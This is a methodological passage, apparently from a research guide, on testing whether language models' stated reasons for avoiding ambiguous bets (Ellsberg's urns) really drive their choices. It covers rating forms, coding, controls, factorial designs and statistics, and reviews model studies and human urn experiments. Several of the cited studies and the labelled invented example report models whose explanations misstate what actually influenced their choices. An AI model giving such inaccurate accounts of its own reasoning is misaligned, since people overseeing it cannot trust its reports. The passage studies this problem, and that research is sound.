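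Comparing the two kinds of conversation can also reveal when a model has fitted its reasons to its choice. Near the matching probability, a model given the same prompt takes the known box in about half of its runs. Suppose it gives missing information 60 points out of 100 after taking the known box and 10 points after taking the unknown one. The importance of missing information may have varied between runs, or the model may have justified whatever it had just chosen. If the points it assigns before choosing don't predict its choices, the second explanation becomes more likely. If they do, missing information may have mattered, but writing down the points may also have pushed the model towards one box.

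### Four formats for the reasons

A tester can let the model explain itself in free text, read the reasoning it produces before answering, have it rate a list of reasons, or have it divide 100 points among them. Each format has its own strengths and weaknesses, which also depend on when the tester uses it.

| Format | Before the choice | After the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | Gives reasons in the model's own words, but writing them may steer the choice | Leaves the choice alone, but the model may justify whatever it picked |
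| Visible reasoning | Appears without a separate request and can include reasons that the model rejects | Covers only how the model composed its explanation, so it needs a separate record |
| Rating list | Suggests reasons that the model might not have considered | Can't affect the choice, but the model may agree with anything plausible |
| 100 points | Makes the model rank reasons, which it may then follow | Gives weights for a choice already made, but may hide doubt behind exact numbers |

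Free text should come first in a new project because it can reveal reasons missing from the tester's list, but an omitted reason is hard to interpret. A model that mentions only the worst case may have given no weight to missing information, or it may have stopped after one good reason. A rating list lets the tester ask about each listed reason directly, but it can also prompt the model to agree with reasons it would never have mentioned.

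The model writes its visible reasoning while working towards an answer, so this reasoning seems to avoid both problems. It can still omit things that influenced the choice, and some companies show users only a summary of it. It also tends to include ideas the model considers and then drops, so a reason that appears there may not be one the model acted on.

The tester should use a separate conversation for each answer format. A model that has just written a paragraph about the worst case will probably give the worst case a high rating too, so agreement between the two answers would be weak evidence that either is accurate.

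### A sample rating form

The proposed form below is for a choice between an oak box with a known even mix of balls and a pine box with an unknown mix. Both boxes offer the same prize. After choosing, the model reads this instruction: "How much did each statement count in favour of the oak box, even if you did not choose it? Answer from 0 (not at all) to 6 (decisively). You may give 0 to every statement."

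| Statement | Reason that it represents |
|---|---|
| Whoever filled the pine box may have wanted me to lose. | Hostile process |
| I could justify the oak box to other people more easily. | Judgement by others |
| I might later have thought the pine box was a mistake. | Later self-judgement |
| The boxes seemed equally good, so the known mix decided it. | Tie-breaker |
| I prefer to avoid uncertainty of any kind. | General uncertainty avoidance |
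| The pine box could have held very few winning balls. | Worst case |
| I had no information about the mix in the pine box. | Missing information |
| I recognised the question as a well-known puzzle. | Familiarity |
| The oak box offered a larger prize. | False, because the prizes are equal |
| An earlier draw from the pine box had lost. | False, because there was no earlier draw |
| Something else influenced me, or I cannot tell. | No listed reason |

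The model's ratings of the two false statements show how readily it agrees. If it gives a 3 to the false statement about a larger prize, then a 3 for the hostile process is only weak evidence that the model holds that reason. The tester can ignore any reason that is not rated clearly higher than both false statements. A high rating for a false statement may also mean that the model misread the problem, which the tester can check by asking what each box pays.

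Each statement should describe a single idea. Yiu and Feldman first planned to ask participants to rate a choice from "very low quality" to "very high quality", but changed the scale to how justifiable the choice was to others after Jach pointed out that people might not know what quality meant here. The statements should appear in a new random order each time, since a model that favours the first of two boxes may also favour the first of eleven statements.

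To get *reason weights*, the tester gives the model the same list in other conversations and asks it to divide 100 points among the statements according to how much each one mattered. Because the total is fixed, the model can give one reason more points only by giving another fewer, whereas on a rating scale it could call every reason decisive.

These weights are only shares, so a model with a premium of 0.02 and one with a premium of 0.20 may both give the worst case 50 points, although the second gives up ten times as much to avoid ambiguity. The weights can also depend on how finely the list divides the reasons. Suppose the worst case receives 40 points as one statement. If the tester splits it into "the pine box could have held very few winning balls" and "the pine box could have held none", and each receives 30, the same idea now has 60 points because the form has an extra line. The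 tester can run both versions to measure how much the layout matters.

### Coding free text

Free text can be compared with ratings only after someone has sorted it into categories. The scheme below, also a proposal, uses the human explanations, the reasons that models have given in earlier experiments, and a few categories for answers that are easy to misread.

| Code | Counts | Does not count |
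|---|---|---|
| Hostile process | "Someone may have stacked the pine box." | "The pine box may hold few winners." (worst case) |
| Judgement by others | "The oak box is easier to defend." | "The oak box is rational." (unspecific) |
| Later self-judgement | "I would regret the pine box if it lost." | "The pine box might lose." (unspecific) |
| Tie-breaker | "Both are even on average, so I'll take the known mix." | "The known mix is better." (unspecific) |
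| General uncertainty avoidance | "I prefer certainty wherever I can get it." | "The mix is unknown." (missing information, if given as a reason) |
| Worst case | "The pine box could hold no winning balls." | "It probably holds fewer." (pessimistic belief) |
| Missing information | "I can't judge the pine box without data." | A description of the boxes with no reason attached |
| Pessimistic belief | "The pine box probably has fewer winners." | "It could have fewer." (worst case) |
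| Familiarity | "This is the Ellsberg paradox." | "This is a probability question." (no code) |
| Question does not apply | "As an AI, I can't receive a prize." | "The prize is too small to matter." (new code if frequent) |
| Unspecific | "The oak box is safer." | "Safer, because the pine box could be empty of winners." (worst case) |

An explanation can receive several codes. For each code, the coder notes whether the model used the reason or raised it and then rejected it. If a model writes that someone might have rigged the box but that nothing suggests it, the coder marks the hostile-process reason as rejected, whereas a search for the word "rigged" would have counted the explanation as suspicion.

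GPT-4's explanation of its choice in Ellsberg's three-colour problem shows how the scheme works. The coder would record the worst case as a reason, because the explanation mentions yellow's lowest possible chance of winning and concludes that red is safer. The coder would not record missing information, because the model gave a range for yellow's chance but did not give the lack of information as a reason. Another coder could reasonably disagree, so at least two people should code a sample independently.

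Their agreement needs a correction for chance, for which Cohen's kappa is a common measure:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders read 100 explanations and apply a code to those that mention the worst case. They both apply it to the same 40 explanations and both leave it off the same 45, so they agree on 85. One coder used the code 50 times and the other 45 times. If they had assigned it at random at those rates, they would agree on half of the explanations on average, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.70. If kappa is much lower for one code, the coders should compare their disagreements and rewrite its definition before they continue.

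The coders should not know which box the model chose or which version of the prompt it received, because knowing either could lead them to see the reason they expect. Explanations usually name the boxes, so the tester should replace "oak" and "pine" with neutral letters and vary which letter stands for which box. Another language model can do most of the coding once it agrees with the human coders on a sample it has not seen.

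### Checking stability across rewordings

A reason that appears under one wording and disappears under another is a poor basis for a prediction. Ge and colleagues use a measure of consistency that works for this check as well. For each problem *x*, the tester finds the model's choice rate *p* under every version of the prompt, subtracts the lowest rate from the highest, and averages these gaps over all problems in the set *X*:

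consistency = 1 − (1/|X|) Σ [max p(x′) − min p(x′)]

Here *x′* stands for the versions of one problem. A score of 1 means the wording makes no difference. Ge and colleagues applied the formula to choices under different requests for explanation, but a tester can also apply it to reason weights by writing the points as decimals, such as 0.40 for 40 points. In the invented example below, a model chooses between the same two boxes under four descriptions of the pine box, dividing its points after each choice.

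| Description of the mix in the pine box | Picks the known box | Worst case | Missing information | All other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "an unknown mix" | 88% | 45 | 20 | 35 |
| "an unspecified mix" | 84% | 40 | 25 | 35 |
| "some mix of the two colours" | 90% | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| "a mix that nobody has recorded" | 86% | 15 | 50 | 35 |

The consistency of the choices is 0.94, but that of the worst case's weight is only 0.65. Under the last description, the model's main reason changes while its choices stay almost the same. The model may be repeating the prompt, since "nobody has recorded" draws attention to missing information. Or both reasons may influence the choice, with the wording changing which one the model reports. The tester can check for repetition by writing more descriptions, some that mention missing records and some that do not. If the weights change with the phrase, the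 tester should treat the worst case and missing information as two candidates instead of trusting the ranking from any single wording.

Chance also creates gaps between versions. Ge and colleagues ran each prompt ten times and found that raising this to 50 made little difference to their results. Most of the models in their study strongly favoured one option, which leaves less room for chance. Chance has more effect near the matching probability, where the model chooses each box about half the time. With ten runs per version, the highest and lowest rates among three wordings will differ by about 27 percentage points on average even if the wording has no effect, which gives a consistency of only 0.73. With 100 runs per version, the average gap falls to about 8 points.

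## Fixing the predictions, controls and scoring before intervening

After collecting a model's reasons, the tester writes down what each one predicts before changing the prompt, because it is too easy to make a result fit afterwards. For example, if a guarantee against rigging leaves the ambiguity premium unchanged, a tester who believes the rigging explanation can say that the model distrusted the guarantee, and if an unrelated edit lowers the premium, the same tester can say that the edit made the offer sound more honest.

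Researchers can easily change an experiment on language models after seeing the results and run it again, because another attempt takes only seconds and costs a few cents. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, ran 2,430 versions of one experiment on anchoring, the tendency of estimates to shift toward an irrelevant number. The versions differed in details such as the model, the system prompt and the treatment of outliers. Depending on the version, the models' estimates seemed to shift toward the number, away from it or not at all.

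Vaccaro wants researchers to register their hypotheses, exact prompts and analysis before they collect data, and to disclose how many prompts they tried in pilot runs. Vaccaro argues that registration is useful even when anyone can easily rerun the published code, because a rerun repeats only the published version and does not reveal the versions that the researcher tried and dropped.

### Turning each reason into a prediction

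A useful prediction specifies an edit, the direction in which the premium should move, and other edits that should not change the premium. The table below gives such predictions for the oak box, which has a known even mix of 100 balls, and the pine box, whose mix is unknown.

| Reason for avoiding the pine box | Edit | Premium if the reason mattered | Edits that should do nothing if it was the only reason |
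|---|---|---|---|
| Someone may have rigged it | A process that nobody controls fills the box | Falls | Privacy; a smaller prize |
| Others may blame me | Nobody else learns what the model chose | Falls | Neutral filling; a smaller prize |
| I may regret it later | The model never learns the result | Falls | Privacy from others; neutral filling |
| Too much is at stake | Both boxes pay a much smaller prize | Falls | Neutral filling; privacy |
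| It could hold very few winning balls | The box holds at least 30 balls of each colour | Falls | The number of red balls is a multiple of ten |
| I lack information about the mix | The number of red balls is a multiple of ten | Falls | Neutral filling; privacy |
| I recognise the puzzle | The same bet appears in an unfamiliar story | Falls | Neutral filling; privacy |
| Unknown odds put me off in themselves | Rigging, blame, regret and high stakes are all ruled out | Stays the same | Every edit that leaves the odds just as unknown |

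The last column lets the tester tell the reasons apart. If the premium falls equally after every edit, the result doesn't support any one reason over the others, even though every fall predicted in the third column has occurred.

Some edits cannot distinguish the reasons. If the tester tells the model that the pine box also holds 50 balls of each colour, the avoidance should vanish whatever caused it. Guaranteeing at least 30 balls of each colour is a milder case of the same problem, because it both improves the worst case and supplies information. Saying that the number of red balls is a multiple of ten supplies information without improving the worst case, since it cuts the possible mixes from 101 to 11 but the box could still hold no winning balls. If the premium then falls, missing information is the better explanation. If it does not, the worst case may be responsible, or the hint may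 have been too small.

Two of the human explanations need a different kind of test. The tie-breaker explanation predicts a premium near zero, so a clearly positive premium counts against it even without an edit. General uncertainty avoidance predicts that the model will also pay to avoid gambles with known odds. An edit can't test this explanation because it doesn't involve anything in the situation that could be removed.

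A model may also infer more from an edit than the tester intended. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) gives the example of a model that is told that a product costs $8 instead of $5 and infers that prices have risen across the market. Similarly, a promise of secrecy might suggest that there is something to hide. The prompt should state which parts of the situation stay the same.

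The tester can also ask the model to forecast how the intervention will change its choice. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) asked vision-language models how their answer would change if the image or the text were missing, and then removed that input. With reworded questions, the actual change exceeded the predicted change in 52 of 64 comparisons. The forecasts also depended on the prompt. On one dataset, the median predicted change rose from 10.3 to 32.0 percent when the researchers removed a remark that no change was expected if the missing input added nothing. For the two boxes, the model would forecast the known chance at which it would switch if nobody could have rigged the pine box. The tester should collect this forecast in separate conversations and treat it as another claim to check.

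### Supplying a fact that the model says is missing

The closest existing template for the whole procedure is Rastogi (2026), *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, which uses factual questions instead of bets. Language models chose an answer from several candidates, each with a short profile, then named the candidate they had ruled out and what its profile lacked. If the missing fact counted against that candidate, adding it to the profile should make the model more likely to choose that candidate.

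In one case, the question was which of two films had the director who died later. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, chose *Nootrukku Nooru* from six candidates and said it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because the profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence to that profile saying the director died in 2010. In a fresh conversation, the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence. It did not switch when Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence about a season of Chilean football.

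The date came from another candidate's profile and was wrong for this film. The test is still valid because the model's only stated objection was that the profile omitted the date. But a date can affect which answer is right, so a switch may be a sensible response to new evidence. Rastogi checked this and found that the effects also appeared in questions where the added fact was not a date that could determine the answer.

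Each of the two sentences was also added to the profile of a candidate the model had never mentioned. The resulting four edited prompts separate the effect of a sentence's content from the effect of its placement. A fifth prompt repeated the original question unchanged, and the models made the same choice in all 1,264 cases.

Part A of the experiment tested three open models with four candidates per question. Part B tested three other models, also with four candidates, and Part C tested the Part A models with six. The table gives the odds ratio for each comparison, followed in brackets by the p-value corrected for all twelve tests.

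| Comparison | Part A | Part B | Part C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact against irrelevant sentence, at the candidate the model ruled out | 3.57 (0.021) | 1.67 (1.00) | 2.13 (0.149) |
| Missing fact against irrelevant sentence, at an unmentioned candidate | 2.83 (0.243) | 3.25 (0.245) | 4.40 (0.017) |
| Missing fact, at the ruled-out against the unmentioned candidate | 1.89 (0.243) | 0.83 (1.00) | 2.04 (0.035) |
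| Irrelevant sentence, at the ruled-out against the unmentioned candidate | 2.11 (0.349) | 1.22 (1.00) | 4.00 (0.0008) |

The first odds ratio comes from 32 questions. In 25 of them, the model chose the edited candidate after receiving the missing fact but not after the irrelevant sentence. In the other 7 it did the opposite, so the ratio is 25/7, or 3.57. The net difference is 18 choices out of about 380 usable pairs in Part A, or just under 5 percentage points. The stated reason seems to have had some influence in Part A, but supplying the fact did not change most choices.

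This result held when Rastogi dropped any one of the three models, but it did not clearly replicate. In Part B, the odds ratio was only 1.67, from 16 questions. Part B was too small to show whether the effect was absent or just undetected, and all its models derived from the Qwen family. Rastogi had designed the experiment mainly to detect an effect at the unmentioned candidate in Part A, and that effect was not significant after correction. The corresponding effect in Part C was, but it depended on a single model.

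The strongest result came from Part C and was unrelated to the missing fact. In 36 questions, an irrelevant sentence drew the model to the candidate it had ruled out, while the same sentence at the unmentioned candidate did not draw the model there. The reverse happened in only 9. One possible explanation is that the ruled-out candidate was usually the runner-up, so any disturbance could tip the choice towards it. It also started with about twice the probability of the unmentioned candidate, although Rastogi could not establish that this explained the difference.

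The relevant and irrelevant sentences also differed in ways other than the missing fact. The relevant sentences named another candidate more often, but the main effect in Part A was larger when neither sentence did. The two sentences also differed in how predictable their wording was to the models. In the one-third of questions where they were closest in predictability, the odds ratio fell to 2.00 (uncorrected p = 0.099). Rastogi therefore does not claim to have shown that the content caused the change.

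In about 32 percent of the specific complaints, the models listed a fact as missing when it was in the profile. Asking also produced many of the complaints, since the models gave one in 20.8 percent of the questions when unprompted and in 72.5 percent when asked. Anyone testing ambiguity avoidance should check that each stated reason could be true given the prompt before trying to remove that reason.

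In 17.1 percent of the responses that a separate rule could check, Rastogi's software for reading the answers recorded as the model's choice a candidate that the model had just rejected. In the film example, the model's reply after the irrelevant sentence began with *Nootrukku Nooru* and then ruled out *The Hole in the Wall*, but the software recorded *The Hole in the Wall*. If this error had remained, six comparisons would have survived correction instead of four. Before looking at any result, a tester should compare the software's readings with human readings of a sample of answers, including answers that discuss both boxes.

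### What a control edit has to match

A control edit measures how far the premium moves when the tester changes the prompt without touching any listed reason. Even edits that seem irrelevant can change a model's answers. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9 percent of 919 medical questions when they changed the patient's gender, and to 14.1 percent when they only paraphrased a sentence. Without the paraphrasing result, the gender result would look like strong evidence of bias.

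Yang and colleagues then reanalysed a published study of how patients' gender and writing style affect medical advice from language models. They compared each edit with a paraphrase that changed about the same share of the text, and only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. The same method still found clear gender bias in a task of guessing people's occupations from short biographies, so the comparison does not remove every effect.

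A control should also resemble the intervention in form. Suppose the tester rules out rigging with the sentence "A machine filled the pine box before anyone chose the winning colour." A good control would be "A machine painted the pine box before anyone chose the wrapping paper." It has the same length, position and structure, but gives no information about the balls. A sentence about the weather would be a weaker control because it would not mention a machine or draw attention to the pine box.

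Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, found a case in which the weaker control, an edit along a random direction, would have been misleading. The experiment tested whether language models' explanations drew on a hint that had influenced their answers, by editing the models' internal activity. In one model, an edit along a direction linked to the hint had a larger effect than the random edit. But a direction fitted to scrambled hints by the same procedure reproduced 61 to 76 percent of that effect, so most of it did not depend on which hint the model had received.

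The effect of location in Rastogi's experiment suggests one more control. The tester can move the rigging sentence to the oak box, saying that a machine filled it. The mix in the oak box is already given, so this should not reduce any suspicion about the pine box. If the premium falls as much as before, the earlier fall probably came from mentioning a machine rather than from the guarantee about the pine box.

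Several control sentences are better than one, since a single sentence may have an unexpected meaning for the model. The painted box might sound like a gift, for example. The tester should choose the sentences in advance and average their effects, because picking the control with the smallest effect after seeing the results would make every intervention look stronger.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a model has an ambiguity premium of 0.12. When asked to divide 100 points among its reasons for avoiding ambiguity, it gives 50 to rigging, 20 to blame, 20 to the stakes and 10 to the unknown odds themselves. The tester then remeasures the premium after a control edit and after each intervention.

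The *control-adjusted shift* is the premium after the control edit minus the premium after the intervention. A positive number means the intervention reduced avoidance more than editing alone did.

| Prompt | Premium | Fall from the original prompt | Control-adjusted shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.12 | | |
| Control edit | 0.11 | 0.01 | |
| No rigging | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| No blame | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
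| Low stakes | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| No rigging, no blame and low stakes | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

Ruling out rigging seems to lower the premium by 0.02, but the control edit alone lowers it by 0.01. Lowering the stakes has no more effect than the control edit. The combined intervention is longer than the others, so it needs a longer control, which here also gives a premium of 0.11.

The simplest prediction is that ruling out rigging should lower the premium more than ruling out blame, because rigging has more points. But the premium is 0.10 with rigging ruled out and 0.04 with blame ruled out, so ruling out blame lowers it more. Rigging, the model's top-rated reason, was therefore not the main cause of its avoidance.

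A stronger prediction treats the points as shares of the 0.11 that remains after the control edit, so 50 points for rigging imply a shift of 0.055.

| Reason | Points | Shift implied by the points | Measured shift | Share of the 0.11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigging | 50 | 0.055 | 0.01 | 9% |
| Blame | 20 | 0.022 | 0.07 | 64% |
| Stakes | 20 | 0.022 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Unknown odds themselves | 10 | 0.011 | 0.03 remains | 27% |

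The model gave rigging more than five times the weight that its measured effect supports, and gave blame less than a third of the weight that its effect supports. The remaining 0.03 could reflect a dislike of unknown odds or a reason missing from the list. This second comparison is stricter, because a model might rank its reasons correctly even if 50 points are not meant as exactly half of the effect. The tester should state in advance which comparison will decide the result.

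Researchers have compared stated and measured weights before, though not for ambiguity. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) used models fine-tuned to weigh the features of options such as condos in particular ways. It estimated the weights from thousands of choices and compared them with the weights the models reported.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, did something similar without training the models. They described pairs of options, such as two drugs, by four features and used many choices to infer how much weight each feature had in the models' decisions. The inferred weights predicted 80 percent of new choices, but the feature a model named as most important had the largest weight only 61 percent of the time. When one of the features was irrelevant, such as the thickness of a label's border, the models named it in fewer than 1 percent of their answers.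 When they were wrong, they usually named another relevant feature, much as the model in the invented example names rigging, a sensible reason to avoid an unknown box.

### When the separate effects add up

The shares in the example are meaningful only if the effects are *additive*, meaning that removing one reason lowers the premium by the same amount whether or not the other reasons are present. As a first check, the combined intervention, which removes all three reasons, lowers the premium by 0.08, and this equals the sum of the separate shifts (0.01, 0.07 and 0.00).

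The check works only with control-adjusted shifts. The unadjusted falls add up to 0.11 and the combined fall is 0.09, because the sum includes the 0.01 effect of editing three times and the combined fall includes it only once. Without the adjustment, this gap might suggest that the reasons overlap.

If rigging and blame were each enough to make the model avoid ambiguity, removing either one alone might lower the premium only from 0.11 to 0.10, while removing both might lower it to 0.03. A tester who removed only one reason at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered much.

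Two interactions could cancel each other out and still leave a matching total. To find them, the tester can measure every combination of the three removals, which takes eight prompts, including the control, instead of five. *Causal inference from 2^k factorial designs using the potential outcomes model* (2012) describes this as an efficient way to measure several effects and their interactions. One of the extra prompts removes blame and lowers the stakes but leaves the possibility of rigging. If the premium on that prompt is 0.04, the suspicion of rigging adds only 0.01 on its own. If it is 0.10, the suspicion of rigging is a strong reason on its own, and the other reasons had masked it.

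If the effects are additive, the tester can use all eight prompts to estimate each effect. For rigging, the tester can compare the four prompts that rule it out with the four that do not. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) explains how giving up this assumption reduces precision. The estimated effect of removing only rigging then depends on two of the eight prompts, a quarter of the data, and its variance is four times as large. Interactions are even harder to estimate precisely, so a tester who wants to measure them must plan a larger experiment from the start.

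### Repeats and uncertainty intervals

Every premium in the example is an estimate. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes the noise due to a model's varying answers to the same question from the noise due to the choice of questions. For the two boxes, rerunning the same prompt produces the first kind, and changing the wording produces the second.

The tester should compare each intervention with its control within the same wording. Some descriptions of the boxes produce more avoidance than others, and this removes most of that variation. Wang illustrates the benefit with a set of 164 programming problems. Testing two models separately, with one answer per problem, can detect only differences of about 11 percentage points or more. Comparing them problem by problem and averaging several answers to each problem can detect differences of 2 to 4 points.

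Suppose the tester uses ten wordings of the bet. In each one, they subtract the premium without blame from the premium after the control edit. The ten differences average 0.07 and have a standard deviation of 0.02. The standard error is then

SE = 0.02 / √10 ≈ 0.0063

With ten wordings, a 95 percent interval extends about 2.26 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from 0.056 to 0.084. The results below assume that the other comparisons vary by the same amount.

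| Comparison | Estimate | 95% interval | p-value | p-value after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift without rigging | 0.01 | −0.004 to 0.024 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Shift without blame | 0.07 | 0.056 to 0.084 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Shift at low stakes | 0.00 | −0.014 to 0.014 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blame shift minus rigging shift | 0.06 | 0.046 to 0.074 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

The last row directly tests whether the model ranked these two reasons correctly. This test is needed because the blame shift could be significant and the rigging shift not, even if the two effects were nearly the same size. The interval for the difference lies well above zero. The interval for rigging also excludes the shift of 0.055 predicted from its 50 points.

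The additivity check is less precise because it combines several noisy premiums. If their errors are independent and about equal, its interval would extend by roughly 0.03 or more in each direction, so an interaction of 0.02 could easily go undetected.

More runs of each prompt would not help much if the wordings really differ. Suppose the standard deviation of 0.02 combines a spread of 0.016 between wordings with 0.012 of noise from running each prompt ten times. Running each prompt 100 times would narrow the interval from 0.014 to about 0.012 on either side. Using 100 wordings with ten runs each would take the same number of calls and narrow it to about 0.004.

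Wang found that when comparing models on standard tests, noise between runs is usually larger than noise from the choice of questions, so the tester should measure both in a pilot. Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce noise between runs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises against it, and Wang notes that it also changes the average being measured.

The sample size in this calculation is ten, the number of wordings, even if the experiment used thousands of calls. Lin warns that treating related answers as independent can make the standard error too small by a factor of three or more. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, applies a stricter standard, writing six paraphrases of most test questions and counting each set of six as one independent question. By that standard, ten wordings of the bet with the boxes are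 a single question. The interval then shows how the result might vary with other descriptions of this bet, so a claim about ambiguity in general would need several different situations.

### Correcting for several tests

If none of the reasons has any effect, twelve independent tests at the usual 5 percent level have a 46 percent chance of producing at least one significant result. The Holm procedure limits this chance to 5 percent. With four tests, it multiplies the smallest p-value by four, the next by three, and so on, then raises any corrected value that is lower than the one before it to match. In the example, the correction raises the p-value for rigging from 0.15 to 0.30.

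The correction changed the result of Rastogi's main comparison. In Part A, the effect of the missing fact at the unmentioned candidate had an uncorrected p-value of 0.035. This was the sixth smallest of twelve p-values, so the procedure multiplied it by seven, giving 0.24.

The tester must decide in advance which tests to correct together. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects for every comparison, including those a researcher might be tempted to leave out. Lin recommends choosing a few main tests beforehand, correcting those together and labelling the rest as exploratory. The four comparisons in the example would make a sensible main group. Tests of other prizes, models or kinds of observer could then suggest new predictions without weakening the main ones.

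### Deciding what will count as no effect

To support a claim that rigging had no influence, the tester must first state the largest shift that would count as negligible, and the whole confidence interval must then lie within that limit. A p-value of 0.15 is not enough. Kaplan uses such tests so that a finding of no change includes a limit on how large an undetected change might be.

If the limit for a negligible effect is 0.02 in either direction, the stakes had a negligible effect, because the interval for stakes runs from −0.014 to 0.014. The interval for rigging extends to 0.024, so a small effect remains possible. Detecting a true shift of 0.01 with 80 percent probability would take a little over 30 wordings, assuming the same standard deviation as before.

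Kaplan's experiments also include a null test, which compares two independent samples from an unchanged model. A tester can do the same by measuring the original premium twice. If the two results differ by 0.03, a shift of 0.01 is too small to interpret, whatever its calculated interval.

The plan should also set rules for results that would be hard to interpret. Vaccaro recommends rules such as switching to harder questions if a model answers more than 90 percent correctly in the pilot. For the two boxes, the plan could exclude models that still choose the oak box when it holds only five winning balls, and specify how to count refusals. It should also fix the exact model version and reasoning setting. After Kaplan trained one model on harmful medical advice, its answers barely changed when it reasoned before answering, but changed steadily with the share of harmful advice when reasoning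 was off.

Before a failed prediction counts against a stated reason, the tester needs to check whether the intervention changed what it was meant to change. Eftekharizadeh argues that when an intervention does not outperform its control, the researcher may conclude only that the tested influence is "not established", because the influence may take a route that the intervention missed. If the model's choices shift only slightly after a guarantee against rigging, this could mean that suspicion hardly mattered or that the model still suspected the box was rigged. The tester can ask the model in separate conversations whether anyone could have arranged the balls against the player. If it often says yes, the guarantee did not remove the suspicion, and the small shift is weak evidence about how much suspicion mattered.

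## Removing the suspicion of an adversary or a critical observer

People may avoid an ambiguous urn because they suspect whoever filled it of cheating, or because they fear criticism if they lose. If so, removing the suspected cheat or the critic should reduce the avoidance. Researchers have tested this with people in several ways, with conflicting results.

### When avoiding the urn makes sense

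Suppose a bettor has no dislike of ambiguity. They think that half the balls win on average, unless the person who filled the urn has cheated and left no winning balls at all. If they give cheating a probability *s*, their chance of winning is

P(win) = 0.5 × (1 − s)

A one-in-five suspicion (*s* = 0.2) lowers the chance of winning to 0.40, which is enough to produce an ambiguity premium of 0.10. Averaging over the two winning colours corrects for a fixed belief that the urn is short of red balls, but not for suspicion, because a cheat would rig the urn against whichever colour the bettor has.

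The other party can have an advantage without cheating. Chen (2024), in *Is ambiguity aversion a preference?*, points out that the experimenter usually knows the mix of balls in the urn and the subject does not, much as a used-car dealer knows more than the buyer. Suppose someone looks inside an urn of 100 balls and offers a bet only when fewer than half of them win. If every mix was equally likely to begin with, the urns used for these bets hold about 25 winning balls on average, so refusing is sensible. But an experimenter offers the bet whatever the urn holds, so Chen suspects that people in Ellsberg experiments are using a good rule of thumb where it doesn't apply.

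A language model could have learned the same rule from its training text. A prompt that describes the mix only as unknown also does not specify who filled the box or what that person wanted.

### Changing who fills the urn

Before testing suspicion in *A Test of Mechanical Ambiguity*, Oechssler and Roomets (2014) used 40 experiments on Ellsberg's problems to estimate how common ambiguity avoidance is among people. The share of subjects classified as ambiguity averse ranged from 8 to 93 percent and averaged 56.6 percent. The average was 51.2 percent in the experiments that ruled out simple tie-breaking, for example by paying more for the ambiguous bet. A model that chooses the known urn in every run is therefore more consistent than a typical group of people. Some of the spread may come from how the ambiguous urns were produced, since Li, Fairley and Fenneman (2024), in *Does it matter how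 we produce ambiguity in experiments?*, found four methods in a survey of 69 studies.

Oechssler and Roomets then built an urn whose mix of marbles nobody controlled and not even the experimenters could know in advance. Students hammered nails into a plywood board before they knew what it was for. The board became the back wall of a box, and the students learned that one of them would later drop 21 rubber balls through it. Each ball would bounce off the nails into a white or a black bag, adding a yellow or a blue marble to an urn that already held 9 green ones.

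Each student placed one bet for a prize of 6 euros. They could bet on green, which had a known chance of 9 in 30, or on the unknown colour, blue or yellow, that the experimenters had assigned to them. Anyone who thought blue and yellow equally likely would expect 10.5 marbles of each and should have bet on the assigned colour.

Of the 121 students who saw the machine, 45.5 percent bet on green, compared with 37.7 percent of the 53 students who were told only that the mix of blue and yellow was unknown. The difference was not statistically significant, and it was in the opposite direction from what the suspicion explanation predicts. The usual 95 percent interval runs from about 8 percentage points fewer bets on green with the machine to about 23 points more, so the machine could have reduced ambiguity avoidance slightly but probably not by much. The students' answers to a question about whether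 anyone could have manipulated the mix did not predict their choices either.

The comparison group may have had little suspicion to begin with, though. Both groups read that half of the participants were choosing between blue and green and half between yellow and green. An experimenter who put in few blue marbles would have helped everyone betting on yellow, so rigging the urn would not have saved much money.

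The students also explained their choices. All 40 in these two groups who said green was safer had bet on green. With the ordinary urn, 15 of the 20 green bettors gave this reason, compared with 25 of the 55 with the machine. The students may have explained similar choices differently depending on where the ambiguity came from, although the two groups came partly from different universities and one student sorted all the answers.

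Dominiak and Duersch (2015), in *Benevolent and Malevolent Ellsberg Games*, had some subjects fill the urn that others bet on, and varied how the fillers were paid. The fillers added 20 black or yellow balls, in any mix, to 10 red ones. The bettors then answered both of Ellsberg's three-colour questions, with 4 euros at stake in each. A friendly filler earned whatever the bettor won, while a hostile filler started with 12 euros and lost whatever the bettor won. For a third group of bettors, the experimenter filled the urn.

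Seven of 31 bettors (22.6 percent) chose the known odds in both questions when a friendly person filled the urn, compared with 16 of 33 (48.5 percent) when a hostile person filled it and 23 of 40 (57.5 percent) with the experimenter's urn. Because the last two rates are close, Dominiak and Duersch conclude that people see the standard experiment as a game against the experimenter. In the published version, *Interactive Ellsberg tasks* (2019), they estimate that at least a quarter of people treat the situation as interactive.

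This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the experiment had no neutral filler. Someone who takes the known odds in both questions wins one of the two bets on average, whatever the filler does. Someone who bets on black both times wins 4/3 bets on average if the filler added 20 black balls, but only 2/3 if the filler added none. A friendly filler therefore removes a threat but also lets the bettor hope that they will both choose the same colour. That hope could explain the low rate of 22.6 percent even if nobody distrusted the experimenter.

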